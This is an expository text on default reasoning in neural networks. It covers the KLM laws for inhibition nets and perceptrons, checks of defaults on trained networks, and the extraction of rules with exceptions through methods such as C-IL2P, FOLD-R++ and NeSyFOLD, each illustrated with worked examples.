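| Every statement's pattern leads to a single settled state | C | reflexivity, cut, cautious monotony and the two laws about equivalent premises and weaker conclusions |
| No cycles | CL | C plus loop |
| No cycles, and the nodes that carry meaning are antitone | P | CL plus "or" |
| As for C, with no inhibitory connections | CM | C plus full monotony |
| As for P, with no inhibitory connections | M | C plus contraposition |

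The Loop rule applies to chains that return to their start. If A ⇒ B, B ⇒ C and C ⇒ A, then each of the three normally implies the others. The same holds for longer chains. Contraposition turns A ⇒ B into "not B ⇒ not A".

According to the theorem, every net in a class obeys the laws of its system. Conversely, for every consistent set of defaults that obeys the laws, some net in the class has exactly those defaults. This converse shows that the laws capture everything that all such nets have in common. But Leitgeb proves it by building a net to have the given defaults, which is a form of programming.

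Only the first half applies to an already trained network, and only if its patterns combine as the theorem requires. Leitgeb argues that this requirement is natural for "and". If one node detects red things and another detects large things, a large red thing activates both. He concedes that there is less independent reason for his conditions on "or" and "not", and that he adopted them mainly to prove the result for system P.

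### Typical inputs to a perceptron

A multilayer perceptron is the ordinary layered network in which signals run from input to output. It always settles, but its activations are graded, so the on-or-off theorem doesn't directly apply. Giordano and Theseider Dupré treat each unit as a concept, and an input belongs to the concept to the degree that it activates the unit. The most typical members are the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. "Normally, C's are D's" then means the most typical C's are D's.

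Suppose a network has units for "bird", "flies" and "penguin", and someone shows it three photographs:

| Photograph | `bird` | `flies` | `penguin` | `bird` and `penguin` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gull | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Penguin | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The last column shows the lower of the two activations, a common way to combine degrees with "and". The robin is the most typical bird, and its activation of `flies` is high, so typical birds fly. The most typical animal that is both a bird and a penguin is the penguin, and its activation of `flies` is low. Adding the condition "penguin" removes the conclusion because it changes which photograph is most typical.

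Each concept has its own ranking, so one animal can be a more typical horse than another but a less typical zebra. In this example, the default about birds depends only on the robin, so a single odd photograph with a higher activation could overturn it. Rounding activations to a few levels produces ties, which usually leave more inputs in the typical group.

Giordano and Theseider Dupré also read the weights as defaults. In their example, having a boss counts 100 towards being a typical employee. In a perceptron, each connection into a unit becomes a default with the same weight. The signal would run from a `boss` unit to an `employee` unit, but the default runs from being an employee to having a boss.

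### What researchers have proved

*From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (2021) gives the central result that the rankings obtained from a perceptron's activations satisfy the weighted defaults obtained from its connections. This holds if each unit's output rises with its input and lies between 0 and 1, as it does for the standard logistic unit. *On the KLM properties of a fuzzy DL with Typicality* (2021) uses a weaker requirement that also covers units whose output is flat over part of the input range.

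The result guarantees that the two descriptions agree, but this is less surprising than it may sound, because both an employee's typicality and the activation of the `employee` unit depend on a weighted sum of features. In a later version of the theory, the condition for satisfying the defaults is the equation that gives the unit's output.

The same paper on the laws found that most of them hold for graded typicality, depending on how one states them and how one combines degrees. A small example shows why the wording matters. Suppose that a conclusion counts as holding if its activation is at least 0.8, and that two inputs activate three units as follows:

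| Input | A | B | C | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| y | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The typical A is x, which meets the threshold for both B and C. Under cautious monotony, the typical "A and B" should therefore be a C. But the typical "A and B" is y, whose activation of C is only 0.10.

A stricter test avoids this problem by requiring typical A's to activate B at least as strongly as they activate A. Adding B as a condition then leaves the typical group unchanged, so C still follows. In this example, x fails the stricter test for B, so cautious monotony no longer applies. With a lower threshold for accepting defaults, cautious monotony may fail.

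### Checking defaults on trained networks

*A preferential interpretation of MultiLayer Perceptrons in a conditional logic with typicality* (Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues, 2024) uses two methods to check whether a trained network satisfies a proposed default. Model checking looks for counterexamples in a given collection of inputs. Entailment looks for them among all possible inputs, usually after rounding the values to a few levels.

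*A Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Verification and Explanation* (Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues, 2023), a shorter report, describes tests on networks that recognise emotions from faces. The researchers took 5,975 photographs that showed surprise, fear, happiness or anger, and used a program to measure the contraction of particular facial muscles. They then trained a network with hidden layers of 1,800, 1,200 and 600 units to classify the emotion from these measurements. They drew defaults to test from psychologists' findings about which muscles go with which emotion, and counted counterexamples among 1,194 test images.

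The entailment test used a smaller network that only distinguished happiness from everything else. Its 17 inputs were restricted to 0 or 1, which gave 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible combinations. The default rule being tested was that typical happiness involves raised cheeks or raised lip corners. The search found 1,446 combinations that counted as typical happiness, and in 4 of them neither muscle group was active.

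None of these 4 combinations occurs in the dataset, so checking only the dataset would have missed them. Alviano and colleagues suggest that a user might accept such exceptions if the dataset represents the real world well and a mistake would do little harm. That seems reasonable for sorting photographs. But 4 in 1,446 is not an error rate, because the search counts every combination of muscles once, no matter how rarely it appears on a real face.

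Checking entailment takes a lot of computation. A program must first find the highest activation of a unit that any input can produce, then search the inputs at that level for a counterexample. With five or ten levels, this needs only a few calls to a solver, but each call can be hard. *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2023) shows that the problem is complete for the class P^NP[log], so it is at least as hard as any NP problem. This remains true even if the defaults come with no strict rules or known facts.

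They timed their solver on artificial networks with random weights, ten at each of four sizes from 50 to 400 nodes, with a limit of 30 minutes per question. With their faster encoding, the solver answered 28 of the 40 questions when activations had five levels and 19 when they had ten. With ten levels, it finished only four of the ten smallest networks, so size was not the only obstacle. The largest networks had 38,240 connections, while the four-emotion network has about 2.9 million between its hidden layers alone, roughly 75 times as many.

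Model checking takes less computation because it needs only the activations of the units in the default, on inputs already collected. This makes it more realistic for large networks, but it doesn't guarantee that the default will hold on new inputs.

### Can almost anything be described this way?

Balkenius and Gärdenfors write that their interpretation "can be applied to all neural networks". They mean this as an advantage, but it also invites the objection that the interpretation applies too widely. A marble in a bowl with several hollows always settles somewhere. If we assigned statements to its starting points and resting places, we could describe its movements as default inferences too. The weighted defaults are open to the same objection, because every perceptron with suitable units has them, including the random networks in the timing experiment.

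Balkenius and Gärdenfors compare their double description to bidding at an auction by raising a hand, where one movement is both a physical event and a bid. The raised hand counts as a bid because everyone at the auction accepts that convention, but for a trained network the researcher often has to choose the convention.

One reply is that the laws are testable and rule out some networks. The network with a weight of −10 fails cautious monotony, the first three-node inhibition net fails "or", and the graded example fails at a threshold of 0.8. A user can apply the laws to check, for instance, whether entering a confirmed conclusion as a new input could cancel other conclusions, which also matters for people who receive explanations one at a time.

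This reply only partly succeeds. An inhibition net satisfies cut and cautious monotony whenever it has one settled state for each input, so a randomly wired net without cycles passes these tests as easily as a trained one. Passing therefore isn't evidence that a network has learned any rules. The results also depend on which patterns stand for which statements, and a researcher who changes the assignment after a failure may be able to make a law hold. The assignment should therefore be fixed before testing. This is easier for a perceptron's output units than for its hidden units, because only the output units have labels from training.

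Particular defaults are a better test of what a network has learned. We wouldn't expect a network with random weights to link happiness with raised cheeks, so it is informative that the trained network almost always does. This shows that the default describes the network's strongest cases well, though not that the network contains it as a separate part. A user can check the default without settling whether the network "really" reasons.

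But someone has to propose each default before a program can check it. In the emotion experiments, psychologists had already proposed them. Without such proposals, the only list that comes directly from the network has one weighted default per connection, which means millions of defaults for the four-emotion network. Getting a short list requires a method that finds the rules itself.

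## How are rules with exceptions extracted from a trained network?

One way to find a network's rules without proposing them first is to write down everything the network does and then shorten the list. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the procedure for a network whose inputs and outputs are on or off and stand for atoms:

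1. Turn on the input units for some set of atoms and leave the rest off.
2. For each output unit that comes on, write a rule with that unit's atom as its head. The rule's conditions are all the atoms that were on, plus a `~` condition for every atom that was off.
3. Do the same for every other set of atoms.

The network computes exactly the immediate consequence operator of the finished program. Every network of this kind can therefore be described exactly by rules with default negation, even if nobody put rules into it.

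Lehmann and colleagues tried this on a network that they had trained on made-up data about the Loch Ness monster, with five atoms. The 32 possible inputs produced 72 rules, 24 of them for `dragon` alone. Simplification left five:

```
immortal   if fairy_tale
animal     if ~fairy_tale
dragon     if animal
dragon     if immortal
attraction if dragon
```

These are the rules that Lehmann and colleagues had used to generate the training data, so the extraction recovered what the network had learned. The second rule makes the list non-monotonic. With no facts, `animal` follows, but adding the fact `fairy_tale` removes that conclusion. `dragon` still follows, because `immortal` now supports it instead.

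An analyst can safely simplify the extracted rules in a few ways. If two rules differ only because one requires an atom and the other requires its absence, the analyst can replace both with one rule that omits the atom. The analyst can also delete a rule if another rule with the same head has only some of its conditions, since the shorter rule applies whenever the longer one does. Logicians say the shorter rule subsumes the longer one.

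The number of queries is a problem because it doubles with every input unit. Five inputs need 32 queries and 20 need about a million. With 50 inputs, a computer running a million queries a second would take about 36 years.

### Querying the network or reading its weights

In *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, Odense (2019) follows a long-standing division of extraction methods into pedagogical and decompositional. Pedagogical methods use only the network's inputs and the outputs it produces for them. Decompositional methods examine the network's individual units and their weights.

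The exhaustive procedure above is pedagogical, but pedagogical methods don't have to try every input. TREPAN, by Craven and Shavlik, queries the network to build a decision tree that approximates it. They report that it scales well to large networks and to problems with many inputs. A method like this can be applied to any classifier, because it doesn't depend on the classifier being a network. However, a tree built from a sample of the possible inputs isn't guaranteed to match the network on the rest.

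LiMin Fu's KT (1994), an early decompositional method, examines one unit at a time and compares sums of its positive and negative weights with its threshold. If a combination of inputs exceeds the threshold whatever the values of the other inputs, it becomes a rule. Analyzing one unit is a much smaller problem than analyzing the whole network, but the rules for separate units then have to be combined. Mayer-Eichberger (2006), in *Extracting Propositional Logic Programs From Neural Networks*, observes that decompositional methods perform better but often lose soundness or completeness.

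Odense gives another reason to look inside the network. Rules can reach the same answers as the network through different reasoning, so high fidelity doesn't show that they describe how the network reasons. He mentions legal cases, where the reasoning behind a decision can matter as much as its accuracy.

The two kinds overlap. Odense lists Thrun's validity interval analysis as pedagogical, although it propagates ranges of activation through the network's layers. The method that the 2020 review singled out as non-monotonic also combines the two.

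### Ordering the inputs

That method first appeared in a technical report from Imperial College, *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 1998), and later in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* under the same main title (Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001). It completed the C-IL2P system by getting rules back out of the trained network.

Garcez and colleagues place the possible inputs in a partial order, in which some inputs rank above others and some pairs are unranked. They use pruning rules based on this order to skip queries to the network, and simplification rules to shorten the list of extracted rules.

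A single unit is enough to see why an order helps. Suppose the inputs a, b and c are each 1 for true or −1 for false, and the unit turns on when

```
2a + b − 2c > 2.5
```

Each input helps to turn the unit on when its setting has the same sign as its weight. The helpful setting is therefore 1 for a and b, and −1 for c, which has a negative weight. We can rank one input vector above another if it has all the other's helpful settings and at least one more. Moving up in this order can only raise the sum, so any vector above one that turns the unit on will also turn it on, and any vector below one that leaves it off will also leave it off. We don't need to query these vectors.

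The search starts at the top, with every input at its helpful setting, and works down by changing one input at a time:

| Query | a | b | c | 2a + b − 2c | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 5 | on |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | on |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | off |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | off |

These four queries determine the unit's output for all eight vectors, because each of the remaining four lies below query 3 or query 4 and must leave the unit off. Three queries would have been enough if the search had started with query 2, since its answer implies the answer to query 1. The search uses the signs of the weights but not their sizes, because the answers come from running the unit.

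The next step is to find the minimal activating vectors, which turn the unit on although every vector below them leaves it off. Here there is only one, the vector in query 2, and its helpful settings are that a is true and c is false. They become the conditions of the rule:

```
output if a and ~c
```

The rule leaves out b because the unit still comes on in query 2, where b has its unhelpful setting, so b can't make a difference once a is true and c is false. The exhaustive procedure would have produced two rules, one with b and one with `~b`, and then merged them. Using the order avoids producing both.

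### What happens when c becomes known

Suppose a user knows that a is true and knows nothing about b or c. By the convention for default negation, the user enters −1 for both. The sum is 3, so the unit comes on, and the rule gives the same conclusion because nothing shows that c is true. If the user then learns that c is true and changes its input to 1, the sum falls to −1 and the unit goes off. In the rule, `~c` fails and `output` no longer follows. Learning that b is also true wouldn't restore the conclusion, because the sum would rise only to 1, which is too low to turn the unit back on.

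When inputs are 1 and −1, users can also enter 0 for missing information, but this changes the answers. With a at 1 and the other two at 0, the sum is 2 and the unit stays off, so the user draws no conclusion from a alone. With a and b at 1 and c at 0, the sum is 3 and the unit comes on. Learning that c is true would turn it off again, so the unit still has a revocable conclusion, but it now follows from a and b together. The extracted rule describes the unit only for users who enter −1 for whatever they don't know, because the search never tried an input of 0.

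### Why the search misses nothing

Extraction is sound if every extracted rule is true of the network, and complete if the rules cover everything the network does. For a single unit, the order makes both properties easy to prove.

The rules are sound because any input that satisfies a rule's conditions has all the helpful settings of the minimal vector behind that rule, so it is either that vector or one above it. The minimal vector turns the unit on, so the input does too.

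The extracted rules are complete, meaning they cover every input that turns the unit on. Starting from any such input, we can change helpful settings to unhelpful ones, one at a time, for as long as the unit stays on. Because the number of inputs is finite, this process ends at a minimal activating vector, and the rule for that vector covers the original input. The search can't have missed the vector, because it skips only vectors below one that leaves the unit off.

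The argument for a single unit also applies to a network with hidden layers, as long as each input pushes the output in only one direction, whatever the other inputs are. This is guaranteed if, for each input, every path to the output has the same overall sign, where two negative weights along a path make a positive. The argument also holds for graded units, since their activation rises with their input.

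Garcez and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound and complete for a class of networks they call regular. Mayer-Eichberger says that this result depends on the structure of the weights and that the algorithm is neither sound nor complete on arbitrary networks.

Exceptions alone do not break the argument. In the rules about the penguin on the plane, being a bird always counts for flying, being a penguin always counts against it, and being aboard always counts for it. Even an exception to an exception leaves each input with one direction. The difficulty comes when the same atom is a condition in one rule and an exception in another rule with the same head. Take an alarm on a water system:

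```
alert if pump and ~flow
alert if flow and ~pump
```

Water should flow exactly when the pump runs. A running pump without flow suggests a blockage, and flow while the pump is off suggests a leak. Neither value of `pump` always favors an alert, because its effect depends on `flow`.

A search that ranked inputs as before would fail here. Suppose it treats "true" as the setting that favors an alarm for both pump and flow. The top vector then has the pump running and water flowing. The alarm is off there, so the search rules out an alarm for every other vector and stops after one query with no rules. The empty list is sound because it contains nothing false, but it misses both faults. A search that started with the pump on and no flow would do worse. It would find the alarm on, assume that adding flow could not turn it off, and output `alert if pump`, which is false whenever the system works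 normally.

### Splitting the network

For non-regular networks, the method of Garcez and colleagues becomes decompositional: it splits the network into subnetworks. They show that these subnetworks always contain regularities, so the same algorithm can be applied to them.

A network for the water alarm needs two hidden units. One, which we can call `any`, comes on when at least one of its inputs is true, and the other, `both`, comes on when both are. The alarm unit has a positive weight from `any` and a negative weight from `both`. Each of the three units taken separately has inputs that push in only one direction, so the search works on all of them:

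```
any   if pump
any   if flow
both  if pump and flow
alert if any and ~both
```

To describe the alarm in terms of its inputs, we replace `any` and `~both` with the conditions that make them true. The unit `any` is on if `pump` or `flow` is on, and `both` is off if `pump` or `flow` is off. Of the four resulting combinations, two are contradictory, such as `pump and ~pump`, and the other two are the original rules.

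This substitution depends on having every rule for `both`. If the extraction had missed `both if pump and flow`, nothing would establish `both`, so `~both` would always hold and `alert` would follow from `pump` alone. The missing rule for a hidden unit would thus produce a false rule for the output. Rules without negation don't have this problem, because a missing rule can only lead to missing conclusions. To stay sound with default negation, the extraction needs either a complete list of what turns a hidden unit on or a separate list of what keeps it off.

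The method in Mayer-Eichberger's thesis computes two lists for each unit: coalitions, the combinations of inputs that make it fire, and oppositions, the combinations that prevent it from firing. For the unit 2a + b − 2c, the only minimal coalition is "a true and c false". The minimal oppositions are "a false" and "c true", since either alone keeps the sum at 1 or lower. The method substitutes the unit's coalitions where its connection to a later unit has a positive weight, and its oppositions where the weight is negative.

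In *Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks*, Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger aim to make extraction sound and complete for networks of threshold units. They shorten the rules for each unit before combining them, instead of simplifying one long list at the end. They describe the approach using a search tree that can be pruned, and report a good average running time in their experiments.

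Threshold units make rules easier to combine because each hidden unit is either fully on or fully off. With graded units, "h1 is on" covers a range of activations. Suppose two hidden units count as on from 0.5 upwards, and the output comes on when their activations add up to more than 1.2. The rule `output if h1 and h2` isn't sound, because both units could be on at 0.5, for a total of 1, so a cautious analyst leaves it out. But every actual input that turns both units on might bring each of them to at least 0.9. The network would then turn the output on for all these inputs, and the list of extracted rules wouldn't cover them.

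The example shows why keeping the extraction sound can mean giving up completeness when a network with graded units is split. In their 1998 report, D'Avila Garcez and colleagues say that their way of combining the subnetworks' rules keeps the extraction sound but sacrifices completeness. This is the better choice if the user treats the listed rules as sufficient conditions and consults the network about everything else. It works less well if the user adds a default class, because every case that the missing rules should have covered then gets the default answer.

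Splitting also affects the length of the list. If the output needs three hidden units to be on and each has four rules, substitution can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules. With ten such hidden units, it can produce more than a million. Some combinations are contradictory and others are already covered by more general rules, so the final number may be far smaller, but the analyst has to generate or rule out the combinations first. Keeping the hidden units in the list avoids the multiplication, but the reader then needs to know what `any` and `both` mean, and training doesn't name hidden units.

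Odense separates three sources of error in extraction. Compression error, which occurs in the graded example, comes from turning a continuous range of activations into a few values, such as on and off. Complexity error comes from limiting how complicated the rules may be. Structural error comes from the algorithm, which may search only for rules of a certain form or stop before it finds the best ones. Dividing the activations more finely reduces compression error but adds atoms, which makes the rules more complicated. Odense considers complexity error the most interesting because we can learn something about the network from it, while the other two reflect choices made by the person extracting the rules.

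Researchers still pursue an exact translation despite these difficulties. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) aims to derive symbolic models from feed-forward networks to make their decisions understandable.

### How well it worked

Garcez and colleagues tested their system, C-IL2P, on traditional examples and real-world problems, and concluded that the extracted rules can reach very high fidelity on the problems they chose. This fits the theory, since a sound list of rules can disagree with the network only where it has no rule. Lehmann and colleagues later wanted to compare their own algorithms with C-IL2P, but it was no longer available for a full experimental comparison.

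Lehmann and colleagues report how their algorithms performed on three standard problems. They built the starting lists of rules directly from the published data, without training a network, so the results concern simplification, not what networks learn. Two of the problems, the Monk's problems, classify imaginary monks by six attributes. In the first, a monk belongs to the class if two particular attributes have the same value or if another attribute has its first value. Writing the attributes as ten atoms gives 59,049 possible sets of conditions, and the algorithm reduced the list to four rules.

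In the second problem, a monk belongs to the class if exactly two of the six attributes have their first value. The shortest list the algorithm found for this one-sentence condition has 104 rules. Lehmann and colleagues blame this length mainly on their encoding of the attributes. The condition is also awkward to express in rules of this form, because each pair needs its own rule that excludes the other four attributes. On a laboratory computer of the time, the simplification took about two seconds for the first problem and one second for the second, so with ten atoms the length of the rule list was a bigger obstacle than computing time.

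### Why the order doesn't remove the exponential growth

Ordering the inputs halved the number of queries in the example with a, b and c. In general, the reduction depends on the weights and is smallest for units whose inputs all matter equally.

A unit with 21 inputs of equal positive weight that comes on when more than half of them are true has 352,716 minimal activating vectors, each with exactly 11 true inputs. Each vector needs its own rule with 11 conditions, and no rule subsumes another. The search also has to query every one of these vectors. Adding true inputs to one keeps the unit on and removing any turns it off, so neither result determines whether the original vector activates the unit. The same holds for the 352,716 vectors with exactly ten true inputs, which all leave the unit off. That makes 705,432 unavoidable queries, about a third of the 2,097,152 possible inputs. Adding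 two more inputs of the same weight roughly quadruples the number of required queries.

No pruning rule based on the order alone can do better on this unit. A pedagogical method must either accept an approximation or use other prior knowledge about the network. For networks that need no negation, Lehmann and colleagues suggest using the maximum number of conditions a rule is expected to have. The search starts with the fewest true inputs and stops after testing all combinations with that maximum number of true inputs. With 30 inputs and at most three conditions per rule, this takes 4,526 queries instead of about a billion. If some rules have more conditions than expected, the search misses them, but the rules it finds are still sound.

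A decompositional method can use the weights to determine that all 21 inputs count equally, which allows a more compact kind of rule. Towell and Shavlik extracted rules from KBANN of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold", so a single line, "at least 11 of these 21", replaces the 352,716 rules. Such M-of-N rules can include negated conditions, so they can express exceptions that work together. With "at least 2 of a, b and `~c`", if only one of a and b is known, learning that c is true removes the conclusion.

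Odense gives an example that a single M-of-N rule can't express. Suppose three inputs have weights of 2, 0.6 and 0.6, and the unit's threshold is 1. The first input is enough by itself, while the other two are enough only together. No single M-of-N rule describes this, because such a rule counts all its conditions equally. One can either write two ordinary rules or use an M-of-N rule that approximates the unit but is sometimes wrong. If the method permits only M-of-N rules, the resulting error is structural in Odense's sense.

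### Two correct lists with nothing in common

A network may have more than one sound and complete list of rules. Lehmann and colleagues prove that if the network's function can be written without negation, exactly one such list contains nothing redundant, and it is also the shortest. This is not true in general for functions that require negation.

An example from Mayer-Eichberger's thesis shows how far apart two lists can be. An output is on unless the three inputs p, q and r are all true or all false. His shortest program for it has the three rules on the left, and the three on the right give the same answer for every input:

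```
output if p and ~q        output if q and ~p
output if q and ~r        output if r and ~q
output if r and ~p        output if p and ~r
```

Both lists are sound and complete, neither has a redundant condition, and they have no rules in common. When p is true and q and r are false, the output is on because q is absent, according to the left-hand list, or because r is absent, according to the right-hand list. Both explanations are correct, and combining the lists would not change any conclusion.

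This ambiguity doesn't arise in a network where each input affects the output in only one direction. If an input c counts against the output, we can replace it with a new atom meaning "c is false", which counts in favour. Mayer-Eichberger uses this renaming to treat all of a unit's weights as positive. No negation is left after the renaming, so the proof by Lehmann and colleagues applies, and there is only one irredundant list. For the unit with inputs a, b and c, that list is the single rule with the exception `~c`.

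### What goes wrong if an exception is dropped

Removing negated conditions (marked `~`) makes extracted rules shorter and easier to read, and sometimes it is harmless. Odense notes that one can delete every negated condition from the rules extracted from a feed-forward network whose weights are all positive. Such a network computes a monotone function, so the negated conditions only record which inputs were off during the query.

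With negative weights, one has to distinguish between conditions that look exactly alike. The exhaustive procedure, applied to the unit 2a + b − 2c, writes this rule for the input where only a is true:

```
output if a and ~b and ~c
```

Deleting `~b` is safe because the unit stays on when b becomes true, but deleting `~c` is not, because the unit turns off when c becomes true. The wording of the rule doesn't show which deletion is safe. When a rule mentions every input, as this one does, one more query is enough to test a deletion by changing that input and checking whether the output stays on.

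Suppose a stands for a bacterial infection, c for an allergy to penicillin, and the output for prescribing penicillin. An extraction method that drops `~c` produces the rule `prescribe if infection`. This rule matches the unit's output on six of the eight possible inputs, so its fidelity is 75%. On real patients, its fidelity would be much higher. If 500 of 1,000 test patients have an infection and ten of those 500 are allergic, the rule differs from the unit only on those ten, so its fidelity is 99%.

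The shortened rule also changes how a user responds to new information. A doctor who doesn't know about the allergy gets the same advice from both rules, which is to give penicillin. Once the allergy is known, the full rule no longer applies, but the shortened rule still does because its only condition still holds. Dropping the exception makes the non-monotonic rule monotonic, and the doctor can't tell from the shortened rule that there was an exception to check.

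In most uses, this error is worse than a missing rule. If the list lacks a rule for some patients, the doctor can see that no rule applies and run the network itself. A false rule gives the doctor an answer and therefore no reason to look further. A missing rule causes the same problem if it would have established something that appears behind a `~`. For example, if the list contains `prescribe if infection and ~allergy` but lacks one of the rules that establish `allergy`, patients whom the missing rule should have covered get penicillin, even though the prescribing rule still has its exception.

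## How are such rules extracted from deep networks, and how faithful are they?

An image network takes in more than 100,000 pixel values and has millions of weights, so searching its inputs in order or translating it unit by unit is impractical. Several recent methods instead run the network on many examples, record which units are active, and give the records to a program that learns rules from data. Whether the rules include exceptions depends on both that program and the network.

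### Learning a default, then its exceptions

The FOLD family of learners, designed to find exceptions, began with Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017), in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*. FOLD needs positive examples, for which the conclusion should hold, and negative examples, for which it shouldn't. In their standard example, Tweety and Et are birds that fly. Kitty, a cat, and Polly, a penguin, don't fly. FOLD is also given the rule that penguins are birds. It works as follows:

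1. Start with the rule that everything flies, and add the condition that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones. Here that is `bird`, which excludes Kitty.
2. Keep adding conditions until none helps. Polly still satisfies `flies if bird`, but no available condition excludes her and keeps Tweety and Et.
3. Swap the examples. Polly is now the positive example, and Tweety and Et are the negative ones. Learn a rule for them in the same way, which gives the condition `penguin`.
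4. Turn that rule into an exception and attach it to the default.

The result is the familiar program:

```
flies if bird and ~ab0
ab0   if penguin
```

If the exception had also covered some birds that fly, FOLD could have swapped the examples again and learned an exception to the exception.

In steps 1 and 2, FOLD considers only conditions without negation. The older algorithm that it extends, FOIL, has no such restriction. Both score a candidate condition by its information gain:

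```
gain = t · ( log2(p1 / (p1 + n1)) − log2(p0 / (p0 + n0)) )
```

Here p0 and n0 are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the rule covers without the condition, p1 and n1 are the numbers it covers with the condition, and t is the number of positive examples it covers both times. At the start, p0 and n0 are both 2. Adding `bird`, `~cat` or `~penguin` leaves two positive examples and one negative, so all three conditions tie with a gain of 0.83. If FOIL picks `~cat`, the best next condition is `~penguin`, and the final rule is `flies if ~cat and ~penguin`. This rule fits all four animals, but it also implies that fish fly.

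FOLD treats an example that fits no pattern as noise. When Shakerin and colleagues added a jet that flies, with no other information about it, FOLD listed the jet by name instead of inventing a rule. This is sensible, but a real exception will also look like noise if the data leave out its cause, as when some birds can't fly because of injuries that nobody recorded.

### How nested exceptions shorten a list

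Wang and Gupta (2021), in *FOLD-R++*, made the learner much faster and allowed negated conditions in the default part of a rule. They tested it on census records of 32,561 people, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One run produced 13 rules, including these six, with shortened names:

```
low_income if ~married and ~ab4 and ~ab5
ab4 if gain > 6849 and ~ab1 and ~ab2 and ~ab3
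ab1 if age ≤ 20
ab2 if education ≤ 10 and gain ≤ 7978
ab3 if gain > 27828 and gain ≤ 34095
ab5 if age ≤ 27 and education > 12 and loss > 1974 and loss ≤ 2258
```

By default, the program predicts a low income for unmarried people. `ab4` makes an exception for people with large capital gains, and `ab1`, `ab2` and `ab3` are exceptions to that exception. `ab4` holds for an unmarried 40-year-old who works full time and has an education score of 13 and a capital gain of 10,000, so the first rule fails. None of the other rules for low income applies, so the program predicts a high income. If the same person were 19, `ab1` would hold, `ab4` would fail, and the program would predict a low income.

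We can write the first rule without `ab` predicates. `~ab4` holds in four cases: the gain is 6,849 or less, or `ab1`, `ab2` or `ab3` holds. `~ab5` also holds in four cases: age is over 27, the education score is 12 or less, the capital loss is 1,974 or less, or the capital loss is above 2,258. Combining them gives 16 rules. One is contradictory because it requires an age both at most 20 and over 27, and three are redundant because an education score of 10 or less already rules out `ab5`. That leaves 12 rules in place of six.

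As with the ostrich, adding an exception to the nested version takes only one more line, here with `ab5` as its head. In the flat version, all 12 rules need another condition. If the new exception has two conditions, each of the 12 rules splits in two, because the exception doesn't apply when either condition is false.

However, nested exceptions don't always give a shorter list. Wang and Gupta compared FOLD-R++ with RIPPER, a standard rule learner without nested exceptions, on 15 data sets. RIPPER produced fewer rules on eight of the 12 smaller data sets, but FOLD-R++ produced fewer on all three large ones. On the census data, one of the large sets, FOLD-R++ averaged 16.7 rules and 84% accuracy, against 46.9 rules and 70% for RIPPER.

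A setting called the ratio also affects the length. It determines how few wrongly covered examples there must be, relative to correctly covered ones, before the learner stops refining a default and looks for exceptions. With a ratio of 0.5, the learner found the 13 rules in about ten seconds, but with a ratio of 0 it took about ten minutes and produced hundreds.

Filling in a missing entry can remove a conclusion, as in the earlier examples of default negation. The program predicts a low income for a 40-year-old full-time worker with an education score of 13, no capital gains or losses and no recorded marital status. Adding "married" to the record changes the prediction to a high income.

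### NeSyFOLD: default rules over image filters

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, applied this kind of learner to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common type of image network. A CNN slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter produces a map of how strongly it responds at each place. NeSyFOLD turns the filters of the last convolutional layer into atoms for a logic program:

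1. Train the CNN in the usual way.
2. Run it on every training image, and reduce each filter's map to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values.
3. Give each filter a threshold of 0.6 times its mean over the training images plus 0.7 times its standard deviation. The filter counts as true for an image if its number exceeds the threshold.
4. Put the results in a table with one row per image and one column per filter, and let FOLD-SE-M, a later member of the FOLD family, learn rules that predict the class.
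5. Name the filters that occur in the rules after the objects they respond to.

If a filter's mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 5, its threshold is 9.5. A response of 9.4 then counts as false, the same as no response. This is the compression error that Odense described, and it gets worse when many filters matter.

A typical rule is `bathroom if bathtub and ~bed and ~ab1`, with further rules that define `ab1`. The rules form an ordered list, so exceptions appear both in the `~` conditions and in the order of the rules.

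Padalkar and colleagues tested NeSyFOLD on photographs of rooms, roads and German traffic signs. They got the shortest rule lists after retraining the CNN with Elite BackProp, which makes only a few filters respond strongly to each class. The table gives the results for the retrained networks next to the original CNN's accuracy.

| Task | CNN's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions in the rules |
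|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 92% | 93% | 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 86% | 87% | 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 67% | 70% | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 44% | 49% | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 85% | 85% | 99 |

(The last column counts the conditions in all the rules together. The paper doesn't give the number of rules.)

The rules can describe the CNN or replace its later layers. The list of rules for ten kinds of room describes the network poorly, disagreeing with it on about half the images. If the rules replace the later layers, they match the new model exactly because they determine its answers. But this model is right only 44% of the time, and its filters are as hard to understand as before.

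The low score for ten rooms may be partly because Padalkar and colleagues learned the rules for that task only from the 10% of images in each class on which the CNN was most confident. Unusual rooms, where exceptions matter most, are probably rare among those images. The traffic-sign result is also uncertain, because fidelity had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across runs.

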